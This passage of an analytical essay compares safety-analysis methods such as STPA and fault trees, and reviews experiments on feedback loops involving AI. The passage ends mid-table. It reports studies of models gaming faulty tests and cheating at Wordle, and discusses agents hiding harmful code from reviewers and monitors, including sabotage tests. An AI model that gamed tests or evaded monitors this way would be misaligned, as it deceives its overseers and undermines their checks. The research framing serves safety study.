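If three safeguards each miss 10% of harmful changes, independently of one another, one harmful change in a thousand gets past all three. If each safeguard's miss rate rises to 20%, eight in a thousand get through. If the agent also makes twice as many harmful changes because it is doing twice as much work, 16 times as many get through as at the start. Someone who checked one safeguard at a time would see only that its miss rate had doubled.

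A period without accidents can encourage this loosening. Barrett and colleagues point out that people may take the absence of accidents as proof that the safeguards were unnecessary, when the company was just lucky. In Cooke's model of the Westray mine, managers turn to other priorities once the incident rate is low.

A new model can cause a more sudden mismatch. If a company gives its staff a more capable agent but keeps monitoring rules designed for the previous one, the safeguards are immediately out of date. This is asynchronous evolution, as with Ariane 5's guidance software.

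The agent's explanation can also weaken a review. When the code comes with the agent's account of what it does and why, even a careful reviewer may check whether the code fits that account instead of judging the code independently. Giving reviewers more time would not remove this influence.

The last of the four is a feedback loop. The agent writes code, the developer submits it, reviewers accept it, and it becomes part of the codebase, which the agent reads before its next task. Over months, more and more of the tests, documentation and examples come from the agent. Reviewers and monitors increasingly compare its new work with its old work, so any bad habit the agent has starts to look normal.

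For example, suppose an alert goes off when someone leaves out a security check more than twice as often as is usual in the codebase. People leave it out in 2% of their changes and the agent leaves it out in 20%. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Share of changes written by the agent | Usual rate of missing checks | Rate that triggers an alert | Does the agent's 20% trigger it? |
|---|---|---|---|
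| 10% | 3.8% | 7.6% | Yes |
| 30% | 7.4% | 14.8% | Yes |
| 50% | 11% | 22% | No |

By the last row, the agent's work has become a large enough part of the baseline to hide the problem, even though the agent is no more careful than in the first row and the alert rule hasn't changed. A fixed limit, such as an alert at 10%, would avoid this particular failure.

The loop could also worsen the habit if examples of missing checks lead the agent to leave out more checks. Carlucci and colleagues show how the influence could travel round the loop but do not measure the loop gain, so they cannot tell whether the habit would level off or keep getting worse.

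### What these analyses leave uncertain

A control structure can include a feedback loop directly, so the analyst does not have to unroll the loop or force it into a tree. But the structure does not give the probability of an accident or show how the system will change from month to month. Carlucci and colleagues do not rank the problems they found, because the public record lacks the data needed to estimate how likely or severe each one is.

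Mylius replies that expert judgement may be the best available method when data are scarce and the possible harm is great. STPA also links each unsafe control action to the losses it could cause, so a company can begin with the worst losses. But to work out whether faster monitoring or faster decisions would prevent more harm, a manager also needs to know the actual delays, as in the example of the 70 changes.

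Companies could collect much of this information. Carlucci and colleagues recommend that regulators consider requiring regular reports on measures such as the time from an alert to an intervention, the amount of agent-written code compared with the capacity to review it, and the number and age of exceptions to the rules. They suggest publishing only summaries and giving the full data to an auditor in confidence, because some of the figures could help an attacker. An analyst could use the same figures in a stock-and-flow model or a fault tree.

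The results also depend on the analyst, since two people with the same documents might draw different system boundaries, identify different controllers and find different hazards. Carlucci and colleagues accept this as normal for such methods, which record the analyst's choices so that others can question them. They also used a language model to produce about 250 loss scenarios, which they checked, and another copy of the model to group the scenarios into 35 general types. They call the result a set of candidates because the model's suggestions may have influenced which problems they considered.

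None of the three studies used inside information about a real company's operations. This is a particular weakness for FRAM, because the method is meant for observing how people actually work. Official procedures may require careful review of every change, while a busy developer approves most changes without reading them. Carlucci and colleagues therefore show how the safeguards could weaken, but not that they are weakening at any company.

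FRAM also assumes that people and machines are trying to do their jobs under imperfect conditions, so it is poorly suited to studying an agent that works against the company, although none of the four patterns requires such an agent. An agent like this might learn which changes reviewers rarely read and hide harmful code in them. STPA can include this behaviour, as Mylius's example of the hidden notes shows, but only if the analyst thinks of it. Some companies also test this directly by instructing an agent to sabotage a piece of code and checking whether the monitor detects it.

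## The argument against event chains and the evidence for it

STPA gives no probabilities, so an analyst who already uses fault trees needs a reason to add it. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Leveson argued that the older methods leave out many important causes because they treat an accident as a chain of events. She counts fault trees among these methods because an analyst builds one by working backwards from event to event.

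Her argument has four main premises, and not all of them concern feedback loops. An accident can show that investigators stopped too early, or that every part worked as designed, without showing anything about loops.

### Causes that run in a line

The first premise is that event chains encourage analysts to look for linear causes and make feedback hard to include. Leveson (2020) explains in *Safety III* that "linear" here means one event after another, and that "sequential" would be a better word.

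Her example is the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. As a chain, the accident is fairly simple. Foam broke off the external fuel tank and damaged the tiles that protected the shuttle from heat. Leveson's diagram also covers the years before the launch, and it includes three loops:

- Successful launches raised expectations, which put NASA under pressure to launch more often.
- Safety work delayed launches, the delays added to the pressure, and managers under pressure cut safety work.
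- Engineers kept finding and fixing problems, so managers came to believe that the important ones were gone and gave safety work less priority.

The loop through successful launches is reinforcing. The other two are balancing loops, but they made the shuttle less safe because they held down safety work. The cuts also seemed harmless because accidents did not follow immediately.

In the same paper, Leveson accepts that anyone can describe any accident as a chain of events, but objects that this greatly oversimplifies the causes. This is a weaker claim than saying chains cannot represent loops. An analyst could write out Columbia's loops as a chain of dated events, but only if they already knew about the loops, and they would see no reason to look for them in the chain from foam to tiles.

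Safety researchers also disagree about which methods are "linear". Erik Hollnagel, who developed FRAM, describes STAMP as a "composite linear analysis method". Leveson replies that STAMP is not linear and that Hollnagel's own model is. A more useful test is whether a method's diagrams contain arrows that form loops, as control structures do.

### Where a chain starts and what links it

The second premise is that the analyst chooses much of the chain. Leveson points out that an investigator can always add earlier events, so the "initiating event" is arbitrary. An investigator who wants to assign blame often stops when they find someone to blame. When Leveson studied recent aerospace accidents involving software, she found that most of the official reports had stopped at that point, usually with the operators.

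Analysts also choose how to explain the links between events. In 1995, an American Airlines Boeing 757 was approaching Cali in Colombia. The pilot asked for clearance to fly towards a radio beacon called Rozo, then typed "R" into the navigation computer instead of "ROZO". In the computer, "R" stood for a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations of how the request for clearance led to the pilot typing "R".

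| Explanation | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The captain entered the beacon without the usual check by the other pilot | The crew |
| The pilot changed course without checking the effect on the flight path | The crew |
| The chart identified Rozo as "R", but the computer did not | Makers of charts and databases |
| The computer did not show that the first beacon on its list was not the nearest | The computer's designers |
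| The airline had not prepared pilots for duplicate identifiers | The airline |
| The supplier had not told airlines how its charts and databases differed | The supplier |
| No worldwide standard covered navigation databases | Standards bodies |

Leveson says that each explanation is logically complete, so picking one may reveal more about the investigator than about the accident. But the seven explanations are compatible, and she wants investigators to identify them all. A fault tree could include all seven as events. The example is therefore a stronger argument against naming a single root cause than against using fault trees. Some of the explanations involve feedback, since the computer gave no warning and the crew skipped two checks. The rest concern charts, training and standards.

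STPA also relies on the analyst's judgement, as Carlucci and colleagues accept. But the choice of starting point is more arbitrary for a loop than for an accident like the one at Cali. An investigator at Cali could keep going back in time without ever returning to the same kind of event. In the loop of capability, revenue and compute, going back from capability leads to compute, then to revenue, then to earlier capability. The same loop can therefore be written as a chain that starts with capability, which makes the engineers' work look like the root cause, or as one that starts with revenue, which makes the customers' money look like the root cause.

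### Triggers that could have been replaced

The third premise concerns slow change. In 1984, water entered a tank of methyl isocyanate at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, and the gas that escaped killed thousands of people. A worker had left out a disc that should have kept water out of the tank while others washed pipes. Leveson argues that if the missing disc had not triggered the accident, something else would have. She quotes the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who in 1997 made the same point about major accidents in general.

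The plant had many protective devices, but the company had turned off the refrigeration to save money. The scrubber meant to neutralise the gas and the flare meant to burn it were out of operation for lack of maintenance. An audit two years earlier had listed the plant's deficiencies, and nobody had corrected them.

Suppose workers can make ten kinds of mistake that might release gas, and each kind happens once a year on average. One mistake in 10,000 causes a disaster when the protective equipment is in good order, but one in ten does when the equipment is run down.

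| | Chance of disaster in a year, good equipment | Chance of disaster in a year, run-down equipment |
|---|---|---|
| All ten kinds of mistake possible | 0.1% | 63% |
| One kind prevented | 0.09% | 59% |

At the run-down plant, preventing one kind of mistake removes very little of the risk, while repairing the equipment removes nearly all of it. A fault tree leads to the same conclusion as long as it includes the state of the equipment as an event. Fault trees can therefore handle replaceable triggers by listing them under an OR gate. They have trouble with equipment that gets worse over the years, because a tree drawn when the plant opened would use the figures for good equipment.

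It would also probably treat the devices as independent. Leveson says that a risk assessment of Bhopal would have multiplied the devices' failure probabilities and concluded that the accident was practically impossible. Analysts have long known how to include a shared cause, but they first have to recognize that cost-cutting is one.

Bhopal is weaker evidence of feedback loops. Demand for the chemical had fallen sharply, so the company cut costs, and the cuts disabled the equipment. Those causes run in one direction. They would form a loop if the absence of an accident had encouraged managers to cut further, as it did at NASA. Rasmussen thought such drift was predictable in principle, because people under pressure to save money keep looking for cheaper ways to work. The audit did provide feedback, but it was ignored, so the balancing loop never closed.

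The loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986 is a better example of a loop that undermines a safeguard. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues describe how the shuttle relied on two rubber seals, one backing up the other. When the first seal failed, it led the second to fail too. The backup had also convinced managers that the shuttle would survive a launch in cold weather even if the first seal failed. If a backup cuts the chance of disaster on a cold launch from one in 100 to one in 1,000, but managers then approve ten times as many cold launches, the yearly risk hardly changes. A fault tree with a fixed number of launches would show a tenfold reduction in risk.

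### Accidents in which nothing broke

Leveson's fourth premise is that accidents can happen even when every component does what its designers specified. Her examples include Ariane 5 and the Mars Polar Lander, whose software treated sensor noise as a sign that the spacecraft had landed.

She also describes an accident at a chemical reactor in England, where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water. The programmers had instructions that if anything went wrong in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were. Just after catalyst had gone into the reactor, when the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water, it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and froze the controls, so the water stayed at a low rate, the reactor overheated, and its contents escaped into the air.

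This accident does involve a balancing loop. The computer normally increased the cooling as the reaction got under way, but the rule about alarms interrupted the loop at the worst moment.

A fault tree could still represent the accident. "The gearbox signal arrives", "catalyst has just gone in" and "the computer freezes the controls" would feed an AND gate, and none of them is the failure of a part. The small tree for losing control of an AI system doesn't include the failure of a part either. However, an analyst who starts by listing the ways that parts can break would probably miss all of these events. Leveson complains that many fault trees contain a box labelled "Software Fails", which is misleading because software can do exactly what its writers intended and still be unsafe. A box labelled "the AI model fails" would be misleading for the same reason.

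In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Leveson describes an accident with a reinforcing loop. In 2014, operators at Shell's plant in Moerdijk in the Netherlands were warming up a reactor after maintenance. Everyone believed that the liquid they used could not react with the catalyst, but it did, and the gas it produced raised the pressure. An automatic system then closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, which also trapped the gas. The reaction ran away, meaning that its heat sped it up and made it release more heat, and the reactor exploded.

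The protective devices had worked as designed. The operators expected some alarms and pressure swings during a restart, and their displays did not show how fast the temperature was rising. They thought the reactor was warming up too slowly, so they added heat. The fourth premise and the argument about feedback support each other here, because the loop grew while the people who could have stopped it lacked the information they needed.

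### What defenders of chains can reply

In 2004 Leveson wrote that event chains work well for failures of physical components and for relatively simple systems. In her 2026 paper, she describes her model as an extension of the older one that keeps failures as one kind of cause among several. The remaining disagreement is about how much the extension adds and what it costs.

Accident investigators can point out that they often already look beyond the chain. Leveson says the Dutch Safety Board did an "excellent job" of this at Moerdijk, even though it wrote its report from a failure point of view. But she had to guess at some of the managers' and designers' reasons because the report did not explain them. The official inquiries into Columbia and the Texas City refinery explosion also covered budgets and safety culture, but she helped write both reports, so they are weaker evidence of what investigators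 do without her influence.

Another reply is that industries using the older methods can be very safe. Leveson and colleagues themselves note that commercial aircraft have a remarkably low accident rate, and aviation's recommended practice for safety assessment includes fault trees. But the industry also keeps aircraft well apart and gives controllers time to correct mistakes, so the accident rate does not show how much fault trees contribute to safety.

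Risk analysts have a more practical objection to STPA. They need to know which problems matter most, because the owners of an existing plant probably cannot fix everything. Koivisto (2025), in *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, notes that STPA produces many scenarios even for a simple system and has no built-in way to rank them. Analysts also need to know how much each component contributes to the total risk. Koivisto thinks failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is probably better for that. It is a simpler method in which analysts work out how each component could fail and what would follow.

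Some nuclear engineers in the United States use STPA to find unsafe control actions and then enter these as events in a fault tree.

Chains also suit dangers that happen in steps, such as a cyberattack in which the attacker has to break in, gain wider access and then steal something. In 2025, SaferAI published quantified step-by-step models of how people could misuse AI for cyberattacks. Such a model can supply a number needed to analyse a loop.

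Suppose an attack has four steps, and each succeeds half the time once the attacker reaches it, so the whole attack succeeds with probability 0.5^4, or about 0.06. If AI raises the success rate of two of the steps to 0.8, that probability rises to 0.16. Now suppose each successful attack earns enough money to pay for ten more attempts. The loop gain, which is the average number of new attempts that each attempt pays for, is ten times the probability of success, so it rises from about 0.6 to 1.6. Without AI, 100 attempts eventually lead to about 170 more. With AI, the number of attempts grows by 60% in each round until something limits it. An event chain gives the correct probability of success in both cases, but it leaves out the further attempts that each success pays for.

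### Trials of the methods

If Leveson is right, analysts using STPA should find hazards that the older methods miss, particularly those involving software, people and feedback. Several teams have compared the methods on the same system.

Leveson considers a 2022 study by Jamal and colleagues the most scientific comparison of STPA with HAZOP (Hazard and Operability Study), a common method in the process industry. In a HAZOP, a team asks what would happen if conditions in each part of a plant differed from what was intended, for example if a pipe had no flow. John Thomas, who co-wrote the study, also wrote the *STPA Handbook* with Leveson.

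The study concerned a carbon dioxide removal system at a fertiliser plant. Before the plant opened, an experienced HAZOP team analysed the system and produced 436 actions. A hydrogen fire happened later, and the team had not identified one of its contributing factors, the need to cut off a gas supply when another unit shut down. An experienced STPA team anticipated the fire's causes without knowing about the fire, using only the information available before the plant opened. This team had less than half as many people as the HAZOP team and less than half the time.

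This is impressive, but the study used a system on which HAZOP had already missed a serious hazard, so STPA could not do worse than HAZOP on that hazard. If two methods each independently find 90% of hazards, the second will find 90% of those the first missed. A researcher who looked only at those would wrongly conclude that the second method was far better.

The comparison covered more than the fire. Leveson reports that missing feedback, conflicting commands, gaps in training and other problems also received too little attention in the HAZOP results. She does not say how many hazards of each kind the STPA team found.

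Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) avoided this kind of selection in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*. They divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. The groups analysed the software that controlled train doors, anti-lock brakes and aircraft collision warnings. Each group used fault trees, FMEA and STPA once, on a different system each time, after two hours of training in the method. It then listed the safety requirements it had found.

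| Method | Share of all requirements listed | Share of the types of requirement | Average time | Share of requirements per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes | 16% |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes | 21% |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes | 23% |

The groups using STPA took longest but listed the most requirements. They also listed the most per hour, though only slightly more than the groups using FMEA. The differences in the first column were statistically significant. The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use.

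There are several reasons for caution. The students had little experience of safety analysis. The figures come from nine group reports, three for each method, so the effective sample is much smaller than 21. The shares in the first column add up to 100%, so either no two methods led to the same requirement or Abdulkhaleq and Wagner counted shared requirements more than once. A longer list also scores higher, whether or not its items are important. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner based the types of requirement partly on Leveson's own list of control flaws, which may have favoured STPA. Missing feedback is one of the types, but they do not report results for it separately.

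Other researchers have found smaller differences. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (2017), Sulaman, Beer and colleagues applied FMEA to a system that warns a driver of a likely collision and brakes if the driver does not respond. The results were similar to those from an earlier STPA study of the same system. Sulaman also led the earlier study, so the team may already have known what to look for. The system contains software and several interacting controllers, which should have given STPA a chance to do better.

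Koivisto applied STPA to a backup cooling system at the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland and compared the results with the plant's existing risk model. The system pumps water into a pool of spent fuel if the normal cooling fails. For this system, the model included 40 ways that 27 components could fail, and he could identify all 40 with STPA. The model also included four operator errors, which STPA described in more detail. He concluded that STPA was promising but seemed to offer little benefit for the extra time. However, specialists from different fields found the control diagram useful for discussing the system.

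The cooling system was not a hard test of STPA, because it has no automatic control and operators open the valves and start the pump. It still depends on a balancing loop through those operators, who have to notice that the water level is falling and add more. The existing fault tree combines failing to recognise that the system is needed and failing to operate it into a single event with one probability. That may be enough to estimate the total risk, but it does not show whether better instruments or better instructions would reduce that risk more.

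Some reports favour STPA more clearly. According to slides by Kim, Japan's space agency tried STPA on an unmanned spacecraft and found everything in the existing fault tree analysis, plus other hazards. On an American missile defence system, two people using STPA found so many flaws in three months that deployment was delayed by six months. The American nuclear regulator, the NRC, says that STPA can be more effective than FMEA and fault trees for hazards with systemic causes, and that some of the supporting research is independent of STPA's developers.

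Leveson and colleagues also compared STPA with ARP 4761, aviation's recommended practice, on an aircraft's wheel brakes, and reported that STPA identified hazards the standard process had omitted. Safety engineers discussed the result in the mailing list thread *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761* (2014). Matthew Squair pointed out that the team had reworked an example from the standard itself. Another engineer called this a normal way to compare methods but was wary of generalising too far from it, though he agreed that engineers needed to do better than the traditional methods.

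None of these trials was designed to test feedback hazards specifically. They also used technical systems with control loops, so the results provide little evidence about reinforcing loops that grow over years, such as the one through revenue and compute. Researchers could test feedback directly by planting feedback faults and an equal number of other faults in a system, then giving it to teams trained in different methods. If teams found 60% of the feedback faults with one method and 40% with another, the researchers would need about 100 independent attempts with each method for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Ten teams per method, each looking for ten feedback faults, would be a bare minimum, because a team that finds one fault is more likely to find the others, so its attempts are not independent.

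## Testing a suspected feedback loop by experiment

An analyst can draw a feedback loop that does not exist, or one too weak to matter. In the loop that Carlucci and colleagues describe, a coding agent reads its own earlier work before each new task. If that work lacks security checks, the agent might leave more of them out of its new code, but only an experiment can show how strong this effect is.

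### From a diagram to an experiment

Researchers first write down each link with its sign and a measure. This loop has two links, both positive. When the recent code is missing more checks, the agent leaves out more, and its omissions add to those already missing. Researchers measure both links by the percentage of changes that lack a check.

They then test one link at a time by changing its input and measuring its output. To test the first link, they give the agent the same tasks in two copies of the codebase that differ only in how many checks are missing. In an invented example, raising the share of missing checks in the codebase by 10 percentage points raises the share missing from the agent's own work by 14 points. If the agent writes half of the recent code and people's habits stay the same, the share missing from all recent code rises by 7 points. The loop gain is this 7-point rise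 divided by the original 10-point increase, or 0.7.

Testing each link separately takes little effort, but the measurement errors compound when the results are multiplied. If researchers measure two links at 2.0 and 0.5, each to within 20%, the loop gain could be anywhere from 0.64 to 1.44, so they can't tell whether the loop fades or grows. A closed-loop test, in which the system's output becomes its next input for several rounds, avoids this problem. It also needs a control arm, where the input stays fixed whatever the system produces.

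Suppose the company drops a coding rule, and this adds 1.0 point to the rate of missing checks in every round. In the control arm, the agent always reads the original code, so the effect stays at 1.0. In the closed-loop arm, the agent reads the code from the previous round. With a gain of 0.7, the effect rises to 1.7 in the second round and 2.2 in the third, and approaches 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.3. A one-round study would find an effect of 1.0, less than a third of the long-run effect.

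More rounds also help to show whether the gain is above or below 1. The next table follows a single push of size 1.

| Round | Gain 0.7 | Gain 0.9 | Gain 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.73 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.59 | 1.61 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 2.59 |

If each measurement can be wrong by up to 0.25 in either direction, gains of 0.9 and 1.1 cannot be told apart in the first two rounds. From the third round on, their ranges of possible measurements no longer overlap.

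### Loops that run while a model is in use

A language model can be part of a feedback loop without retraining if its outputs affect what it reads later. Pan and colleagues (2024) described one such loop, called in-context reward hacking. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) summarises it as harmful side effects that appear when a model pursues an objective too hard over repeated use.

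A simple example is a programming assistant that writes code, reads test results and revises the code. If a test is wrong, the assistant may break correct code to pass it. *COBALT* (2026) reports experiments with deliberately faulty tests, in which even the latest models showed considerable in-context reward hacking.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes a test with a longer loop. Models played ten games of Wordle, a word-guessing game, with a way to cheat, and they remembered their earlier games. Two of the five models never cheated. The other three often took several games to discover the trick, but once a model had cheated, it almost always cheated again. This could be a reinforcing loop, or the models might have remembered a trick that worked. Some runs may have been more prone to cheating from the start. Researchers could test whether remembering the first cheat leads to more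 cheating by erasing that memory in half of the runs and comparing the later games.

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, ran a closed-loop test with a control arm. They asked AI agents to recommend songs from a list of 48 new ones. Each agent chose four titles, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. In the control arm, 1,440 agents chose without seeing other agents' choices. In the closed-loop arms, each agent saw how many recommendations every song had received from earlier agents, and its recommendations changed the totals that the next agent saw.

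Hashemi and colleagues ran the closed loop 16 times for each of 13 models, with 720 agents in each run. In eight of the runs, the list also put the most recommended songs at the top. The repeats matter because a song that wins once may just be the best one. If different songs win in runs that started identical, early chance differences must have grown.

The results differed far more between closed-loop runs than between random halves of the control arm. For all 13 models, when the most popular songs came first, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its popularity in the control arm did.

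Hashemi and colleagues compared these results with a well-known experiment in which people listened to songs and could download them. In 15 of the 16 human runs, later choices moved closer to what people preferred when choosing independently. The AI runs showed no consistent shift of this kind, though longer runs might have. The two experiments also differed in several ways, so the contrast may not come entirely from differences between people and AI. The loop amplified early differences, but a song's popularity in the control arm still partly predicted its success, so the agents' independent preferences also affected the outcome.

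*SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) tested a small version of the loop in which AI improves AI. Agents rewrote their own instructions and tools for ten generations, while the underlying language models stayed fixed. In the control arm, the original agent made all the revisions, so improvements could accumulate but the agent making them stayed the same.

| Share of programming tasks solved | GPT-5.6 models | DeepSeek V4 models |
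|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 75.0% | 81.7% |
| After ten generations, improver fixed | 74.6% | 83.8% |
| After ten generations, improver also improves | 76.2% | 86.7% |

The last two rows differ by 1.6 and 2.9 points, or four and seven extra successes in 240 attempts. Chance could easily produce differences of that size, so the evidence for a loop is weak. Comparing only with the original DeepSeek agent would have made the loop appear to add 5 points.

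*Hyperagents* (2026) reports that agents improved in earlier runs made faster progress on a new kind of task than an agent without those improvements. This is evidence that the improvements carry over, but it does not show that each round of improvement makes the next one larger.

### Training a model on its own output

Many closed-loop tests involve models trained on text or images generated by earlier models. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes model collapse, which Shumailov and colleagues reported in 2024. Over successive generations, rare features of the original data disappeared and the models' output became much less varied.

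*RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates one cause with a die. Someone rolls it ten times, then makes a new die whose odds match the results. If no 2 came up, the new die can never roll a 2, and neither can any die made from its results. Ten rolls of a fair die miss at least one number 73% of the time, so the loss usually starts with the first new die.

The outcome changes if the original data stay in use. Suppose the original data are 60 die rolls, ten of each number, and the ten new rolls contain no 2. The chance of a 2 falls from 1/6 to zero if the new rolls replace the old ones, but only to 1/7 if they are added to them.

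Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested this idea by training small language models on children's stories. After each round, the latest model generated as many stories as the original collection contained. Error on held-out text rose from round to round when these stories replaced the previous ones, but stayed level or fell when they were added to the original stories and all the earlier generated ones.

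The second arm had more training data, which could have explained the difference. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore tried a third arm with equally large training sets made up only of generated stories. The models still got worse, though more slowly, so the size of the training set did not fully explain the difference.

They also analysed a simpler statistical model. If the error from the first round is 1, the total error grows roughly as follows:

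| Rounds | New data replace old | Larger sets of only generated data | All data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| Limit | none | none | 1.64 |

When new data replace the old, each round adds a full unit of error. When the old data are kept, the newest batch makes up half of the data in round 2 and a tenth in round 10. The squared error it adds is proportional to the square of that share, so the total has a limit.

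The reply has exceptions. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' test on images of faces, error still rose when all the data was kept, though much more slowly. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on a large accumulation of generated data can perform worse than one trained only on real data. According to *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025), other work has found that collapse can persist even when real and generated data are mixed, so models may need fresh real data in each round. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites work in which stability depends on a high enough proportion of real data.

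Part of the disagreement is about the word "collapse". Gerstgrasser and colleagues use it for error that keeps rising, so by their definition a model whose error levels off somewhat higher has not collapsed. Someone who compares that model with one trained only on real data might say it has collapsed.

The speed of collapse can also depend on whether every generation uses the same random seed, a number that determines a program's random choices. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) trained a small model on its own output for three generations. The share of four-word phrases that were unique fell from 0.98 to 0.15 with the same seed in every generation, but only to 0.95 with a new seed each time.

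The software had applied the same random draws to every text in a batch, which favoured the same words at the same positions. Training made those words more likely, and in the next generation the same draws favoured them again. To separate the effects of sharing the draws across a batch and repeating them in each generation, Liu and Han tested each alone, both together, and neither. In the two models they tested this way, only both together caused the fast collapse.

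This was a real feedback loop, but it ran through the sampling software, and giving each text its own seed removes it. The choice of measure also mattered, because three of the eight models became incoherent even without the repeated draws, while their phrase-diversity scores stayed high.

*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) found that some models became less safe over successive rounds of training on their own outputs, but not under a control version of the training.

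### Text about misaligned AI

A slower loop might run through what people write about AI. If a model behaves badly, people discuss it online, and developers train later models on that discussion. The later models might then learn that AI systems behave badly and do the same.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested how text about AI in the training data affects a language model's behaviour. They trained four versions of a model from scratch, changing only that text. They then asked each version to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of imagined situations. Only some of the questions covered the same situations as the text added to the training data.

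| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations covered | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added on misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The link exists in these models, but the extra text about misaligned AI had no measurable effect on the other situations. The results also changed after post-training, in which developers teach a model to act as an assistant. The version with the extra text then made fewer misaligned choices than the version trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues found other ways of adding such text that caused a lasting increase in misaligned choices, so whether the text increases or decreases them may depend on how and when it enters training.

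The study did not test the link from behaviour back to text, but its results show how strong that link would have to be for a loop gain of 1. The extra 1% of text raised misaligned choices by 6 points in the situations it covered. A 6-point rise in misalignment would therefore have to make people write enough similar text to fill another 1% of the training data, which was about 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) in the main stage of training. The added text included thousands of documents for each situation, so ordinary news and fiction would probably have a weaker effect per word.

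### Loops between models and their users

The Lock-in Hypothesis, by Qiu and colleagues, describes a feedback loop between a model and its users' beliefs. Users tell a model what they think, the model learns from them and repeats their views to other users, and everyone becomes more confident. The group may end up firmly believing something false.

In their mathematical model, people and an AI try to estimate the same unknown number. Each person makes noisy measurements and listens to the AI, whose answer combines everyone's beliefs. People treat this answer as independent evidence, but it partly repeats what they told the AI, so they count their own evidence twice.

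The strength of the loop is the number of people times the weight the AI gives each person times the weight each person gives the AI. With 100 people and weights of 0.1, it is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. In simulations with a strength of 0.9, the group's belief approached the truth. At 1.1, the group became certain of a false value in every simulation. Having millions of users would not necessarily push a loop past the threshold between these values, because, as Qiu and colleagues point out, people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group.

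They also ran a simulation in which a language model played both 100 people with different views on a political or social question and an authority. In each round, the simulated people consulted the authority, which had summarised their views. On all four questions tested, the group moved towards one extreme. People who all consult the same authority may come to agree even if its statements don't depend on their views, so a useful control arm would have the authority repeat a fixed statement.

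Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of conversations between about 167,000 people and ChatGPT. They measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in the users' messages. Over the year, this variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5.

A trend over time is weak evidence of a loop. Two quantities that each triple every year for unrelated reasons will appear almost perfectly related, which is why the steady ratio of compute to revenue in Friar's figures did not establish a loop. Qiu and colleagues therefore looked for sudden changes in the trend on the dates when a new version of the model replaced an old one. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates they could test. When they followed the most active users individually, all six estimates pointed to a fall in variety, but only two were statistically significant.

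A sudden change is better evidence against gradual explanations than a trend is, but a new version of a chatbot differs from the old one in more than its training data. It may write differently or be better at certain tasks, which would change what people ask it. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and recommend randomised trials. AI companies could run these on their own users, and outside researchers could use a browser extension that changes a chatbot's answers for a randomly chosen group.

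### Why a short test can give the wrong answer

Many studies end before a feedback loop has had time to take effect. Recommender systems, such as those that suggest videos, learn from how users react to the systems' suggestions. In *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025) screened 347 papers for bias-reduction methods tested over several simulated rounds or on live users, and found 24 that qualified. Most methods had only been tested on fixed data.

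A good result in one round may also be weak evidence of how later rounds will go. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) reports tests in which language models revised a text after receiving complete and correct feedback on its errors. Some models still failed to finish the task, and improvement in a single step was not enough to judge whether a model would succeed.

The gain can also change after the test. In the missing security checks example, the agent wrote half of the recent code, which gave a gain of 1.4 × 0.5 = 0.7. If it later writes 80% of the code, the gain becomes 1.4 × 0.8 = 1.12, although the agent itself has not changed. The gain exceeds 1 once the agent writes more than about 71% of the code.

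The gain can rise or fall as models improve. Hashemi and colleagues found less herding among more capable models, whereas Abdel Sadek and colleagues found a greater loss of safety in larger ones. To predict the next model's gain, researchers should therefore measure it in several existing models and check whether it is rising or falling.

The hardest problem is a slow feedback route that the experiment doesn't cover. Suppose the loop of missing checks takes a month and has a gain of 0.7. The company also trains a new model on its own code, and this route takes two years and adds a gain of 0.4. In a one-year test, the effect of a single push would fall to about 1% of its original size, so the loop would look harmless. But the two routes together have a gain of 1.1, so the effect would eventually grow by about 14% a year.

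Laboratory tests of model collapse leave out slow routes of this kind. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) points out that formal analyses follow a single chain of models, each trained on the output of the one before. In practice, thousands of models draw on shared collections of text and add to them. The gain of the whole network can be higher than that of any one model, as with the two laboratories that were each below the threshold.

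### Testing the loop of capability, revenue and compute

No experiment can test this whole loop, because one cycle takes years and there is no second AI industry to compare against. Companies can test three of its links now, including the one through research, and outsiders can look for evidence on the fourth.

| Link | Possible test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
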